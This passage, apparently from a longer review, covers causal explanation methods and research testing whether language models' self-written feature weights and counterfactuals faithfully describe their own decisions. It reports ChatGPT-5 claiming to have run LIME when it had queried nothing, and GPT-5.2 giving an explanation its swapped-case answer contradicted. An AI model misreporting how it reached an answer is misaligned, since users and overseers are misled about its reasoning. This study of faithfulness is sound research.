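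The second part is that any non-causal method can fail. Gat and colleagues define a non-causal method as one that uses only the observed texts, their values for the concept in question, and the model's outputs for them. Suppose every review praises both the food and the service or criticises both. A model that uses only the food and a model that uses only the service could then give the same output for every review. The method must explain both models identically, so it ranks the two concepts wrongly for at least one of them. The models' outputs would differ on a review rewritten to praise the service and criticise the food.

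The proof makes this general by adding a hidden concept and two terms to the model. The terms cancel in all the observed data, but not after an intervention, and this reverses the order of two effects. (As printed, the signs of the two terms widen the gap between the effects. Swapping them repairs the proof.)

LIME and SHAP may not count as non-causal in this sense, because they query the model on new inputs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that they fail, though Gat and colleagues present it as a reason to prefer causal methods over the alternatives.

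### What the rewrites have to get right

Nearly all the difficulty comes from assuming that the errors average zero. If the language model also changes the food in the same direction in 30% of reviews when it changes the service, the estimated effect of service becomes 0.5 + 0.3 · 2 = 1.1, since food is worth 2 points in the example. This again puts service above ambiance. Averaging several rewrites of each review reduces random errors but not this systematic one.

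The method also needs a correct causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which, and the graph must make it possible to work out the effect. The graph determines what the language model should keep fixed in a rewrite. In one of the paper's examples, a patient describes a cough and a sore throat to an online doctor, and a classifier suggests diagnoses. A bad cough can cause a sore throat. For the direct effect of the cough, the rewrite should make the cough milder and leave the throat unchanged. For the total effect, it should also let the throat improve as often as it really would. When Gat and colleagues told GPT-4 that the cough could affect the throat, it changed the throat in only one of the two rewrites they show.

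They tested the method on CEBaB, a set of restaurant reviews with edits written by people. The error below is the difference between the effect estimated from each method's text and the effect estimated from the human edit, averaged over 24 interventions and five models. The last three methods look for an existing review that has the new value of the concept instead of writing one.

| Source of the changed text | Error with one text | Error with ten texts |
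|---|---|---|
| Small model trained on human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, no examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Existing review, chosen by a trained matching model | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Existing review with the same other concepts | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| Existing review, chosen at random | 0.66 | 0.54 |

Rewriting clearly beat matching, although matching was up to 1,000 times faster. The small model may have come first partly because it had learned to edit in the annotators' style.

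These numbers are for the 2023 version of ChatGPT. Current models write far better, but their edits may still change more than the intended concept. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* applied a 2025 method for concept-level edits to breast-cancer records and got medically inconsistent patients. Its main tests instead use pairs of real records that differ in at most two features. It also argues that changing one concept at a time misses interactions between concepts.

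### Explanations that a model writes about itself

A language model can also explain its own answer, either by listing feature weights or by writing a counterfactual. This takes almost no extra compute, but it lacks the check in Gat and colleagues' method, where a language model proposes a text and the explained model's output on that text is then measured. If a model predicts heart disease and adds that it would have predicted low risk at a blood pressure of 110, the second claim is a guess until someone runs the model on the same patient's data with the blood pressure changed to 110.

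Counterfactual search makes that query as it runs and can discard candidates that fail. For a written counterfactual, someone has to make the query afterwards, in a new conversation, because the original answer could influence the second. A single query can't confirm written weights, or any other weights.

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested counterfactuals written by language models in a setting where they could identify the nearest counterfactual. They made three small datasets that contain every possible combination of features. The income dataset, for example, combines 80 ages with 24 levels of education to give 1,920 cases. They asked each of seven models to classify every case, and from these classifications they could identify the model's whole decision boundary and the nearest counterfactual for each input. Then they asked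 the model to revise each case so that the model's own classification would change. In a separate run, they asked for the smallest revision that would do this and explained how they would measure its size.

These are the results for OpenAI's o3. Excess distance is how much further the valid counterfactuals were from the original than the nearest valid one, as a fraction of the largest possible distance.

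| Dataset | Any revision: valid | Any revision: excess distance | Smallest revision: valid | Smallest revision: excess distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 100% | 0.16 | 50% | 0.02 |
| House prices | 100% | 0.42 | 40% | 0.01 |
| Heart disease | 100% | 0.50 | 32% | 0.02 |

When asked for any revision, o3 made huge changes. To get a house above $1.5 million, 46% of the time it returned the largest house in the dataset, with 10,000 square feet and the maximum number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. That counterfactual is valid, but it would be valid for almost any sensible model of house prices, so we can learn very little from it about how o3 predicts them.

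When the models were asked for the smallest revision, most of their changes were too small to alter the answer. Validity ranged from 10% to 67% across the seven models and three datasets. The low excess distances in the last column overstate the models' performance, because they exclude the failures, and a very small revision succeeds mainly when the original was already close to the boundary. On average, the models found a nearest counterfactual 15% of the time. A simple program that queried the model on every case in order of distance would find one every time, with fewer than 2,000 queries even for the largest dataset.

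Mayne and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the boundary was too unstable, because 91% of the invalid counterfactuals from Llama 3.3 70B on the income data stayed invalid under all 50 rewordings of the original question. They also ruled out the explanation that the distance measure was too difficult, at least for the reasoning models, which picked the closest of four houses at least 98% of the time. In 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek model, they found no attempt to work out what the model itself would answer. Explicitly instructing the model to do so raised the share of its counterfactuals that were valid only from 21% to 23%. They point out that ordinary training never rewards a model for predicting its own answers in another conversation.

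### Model size and prompts

All seven of those models date from 2025 or earlier. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) covers ten models that are no newer, but they range from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, so the effect of size is visible. Each model classified a text, wrote a minimal edit meant to reverse its own answer, and then classified the edited text. The tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and whether one statement follows from another.

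The share of edits that reversed the model's answer ranged from 3% to 97%, and rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Averaged over three kinds of prompt, this share rose from 4% for the smallest Llama model to 89% for the largest on film reviews, and from 20% to 89% on the other task.

This looks much better than the results of Mayne and colleagues, but the tests differ. Nobody knows the smallest edit that would reverse a film review's classification. An edit in the paper's sample prompt changes "dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience" to "engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising", when one or two of those changes might have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues report that the edited texts stayed close to the originals overall, but a long review can stay close even if the edit is much larger than needed to reverse the classification.

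One of the prompts asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. On average, 46% of the resulting changes fell on evidence that human annotators had marked, up from 40% with the basic prompt. Kalyvas and colleagues write that this prompt lowered faithfulness. It did compared with their prompt that kept the original conversation, which reversed 65% of answers on average. Compared with the basic prompt, the average barely changed (63% against 62%), though it fell by about ten points for the two largest Qwen models on film reviews. In both comparisons, the explanations looked more like human ones but were not noticeably more accurate about the model.

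### Weights and counterfactuals in the same reply

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, tested Claude 4.6 Sonnet, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1 8B on ten entity resolution datasets. Entity resolution means deciding whether two records, such as one for a Nikon D850 and one for a Nikon D750, describe the same thing. The models gave both attribution weights and a counterfactual with every answer.

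To measure agreement, Teofili and colleagues calculated the share of the total weight on the fields that the counterfactual changed. This share was 72–78% for one model, 28–43% for another and 6–34% for Llama, depending on the prompt. Claude has the higher agreement in the paper's text, but ChatGPT-5 has the highest values in its chart. The chart's labels for these two models are probably swapped, because the text's description of how each prompt affected each model matches the numbers only if they are. When the explanations were about single words instead of whole fields, agreement was at most 25% for every model.

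As with LIME and DiCE on German-Credit, low agreement doesn't prove that either explanation is wrong. High agreement doesn't prove quality either, because a counterfactual that changes every field would score 100%.

The direct tests are more informative. The written counterfactuals for whole fields were valid in 63–81% of cases, compared with 82–100% for methods that query the model. One of those methods, CERTA, copies values from another record until the prediction changes, so we should expect its 100%. The written weights also did worse on a deletion test. Removing the fields they ranked highest reduced the model's accuracy less than removing those ranked highest by LIME-style methods or CERTA, so the written rankings had missed fields that mattered more.

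Teofili and colleagues then asked the models how they had calculated their weights. ChatGPT-5 usually described running LIME, including the formula for the closeness weights, although it had not queried anything. In some replies it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb similar to LIME and said it had not run the full algorithm. Llama's descriptions changed from record to record.

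The weights that a model writes can still be a useful starting point. The hybrid method ELLMER takes the features that the model names most often and searches only those, using CERTA or another method. It came close to the quality of the full search with roughly a tenth of the computation.

Tan and colleagues at American Express tried using a model's counterfactuals to improve its feature attributions. They had the model write a counterfactual, checked that it reversed the answer, and then asked the model for the most important words. They tested these words by blanking them out and asking the model to fill the gaps so that the sentiment reversed. For film reviews averaging 213 words, blanking five words was enough in 75–80% of cases for Llama 3 70B, compared with 72% when it named the words without first writing a counterfactual. For GPT-4o the figures were 69–70% and 68%. With 100 reviews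 per dataset, gains of this size could easily be due to chance. The test is also lenient, because the model could fill a gap with a short phrase, and a phrase like "terrible and" can reverse a review's sentiment from almost any position.

### Predicting the model from its explanation

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, which has Mayne as one of its two lead authors, reaches a more favourable conclusion with a different test. A second model, the predictor, sees a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict the first model's answer to a similar question. It does this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

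(accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

For example, if accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the score is 0.3. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of questions, the explanations raised accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, giving scores of 0.11 to 0.37.

An explanation might help predictors only because it is a sensible argument for the answer, regardless of which model wrote it. The paper tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 0.02 to 0.04, which is evidence that they contain some information about the model that models in other families lack. But the replacements provided about nine-tenths of the benefit, so most of it did not come from self-knowledge.

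These results are compatible with the failures that Mayne and colleagues found. An explanation that cites high blood pressure can help a predictor anticipate the model's answer for the next patient, even if the model cannot identify the blood pressure at which its answer would change. A minimal counterfactual has to get that value right. The explanations in this test were ordinary prose, so the test does not show that written feature weights or counterfactuals are reliable.

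The benefit varied a lot by subject, from 0.06 on moral dilemmas to 0.43 on diabetes. In 6–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong after reading the explanation. In one of these, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car continue, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. With the men and women swapped, it chose to swerve.
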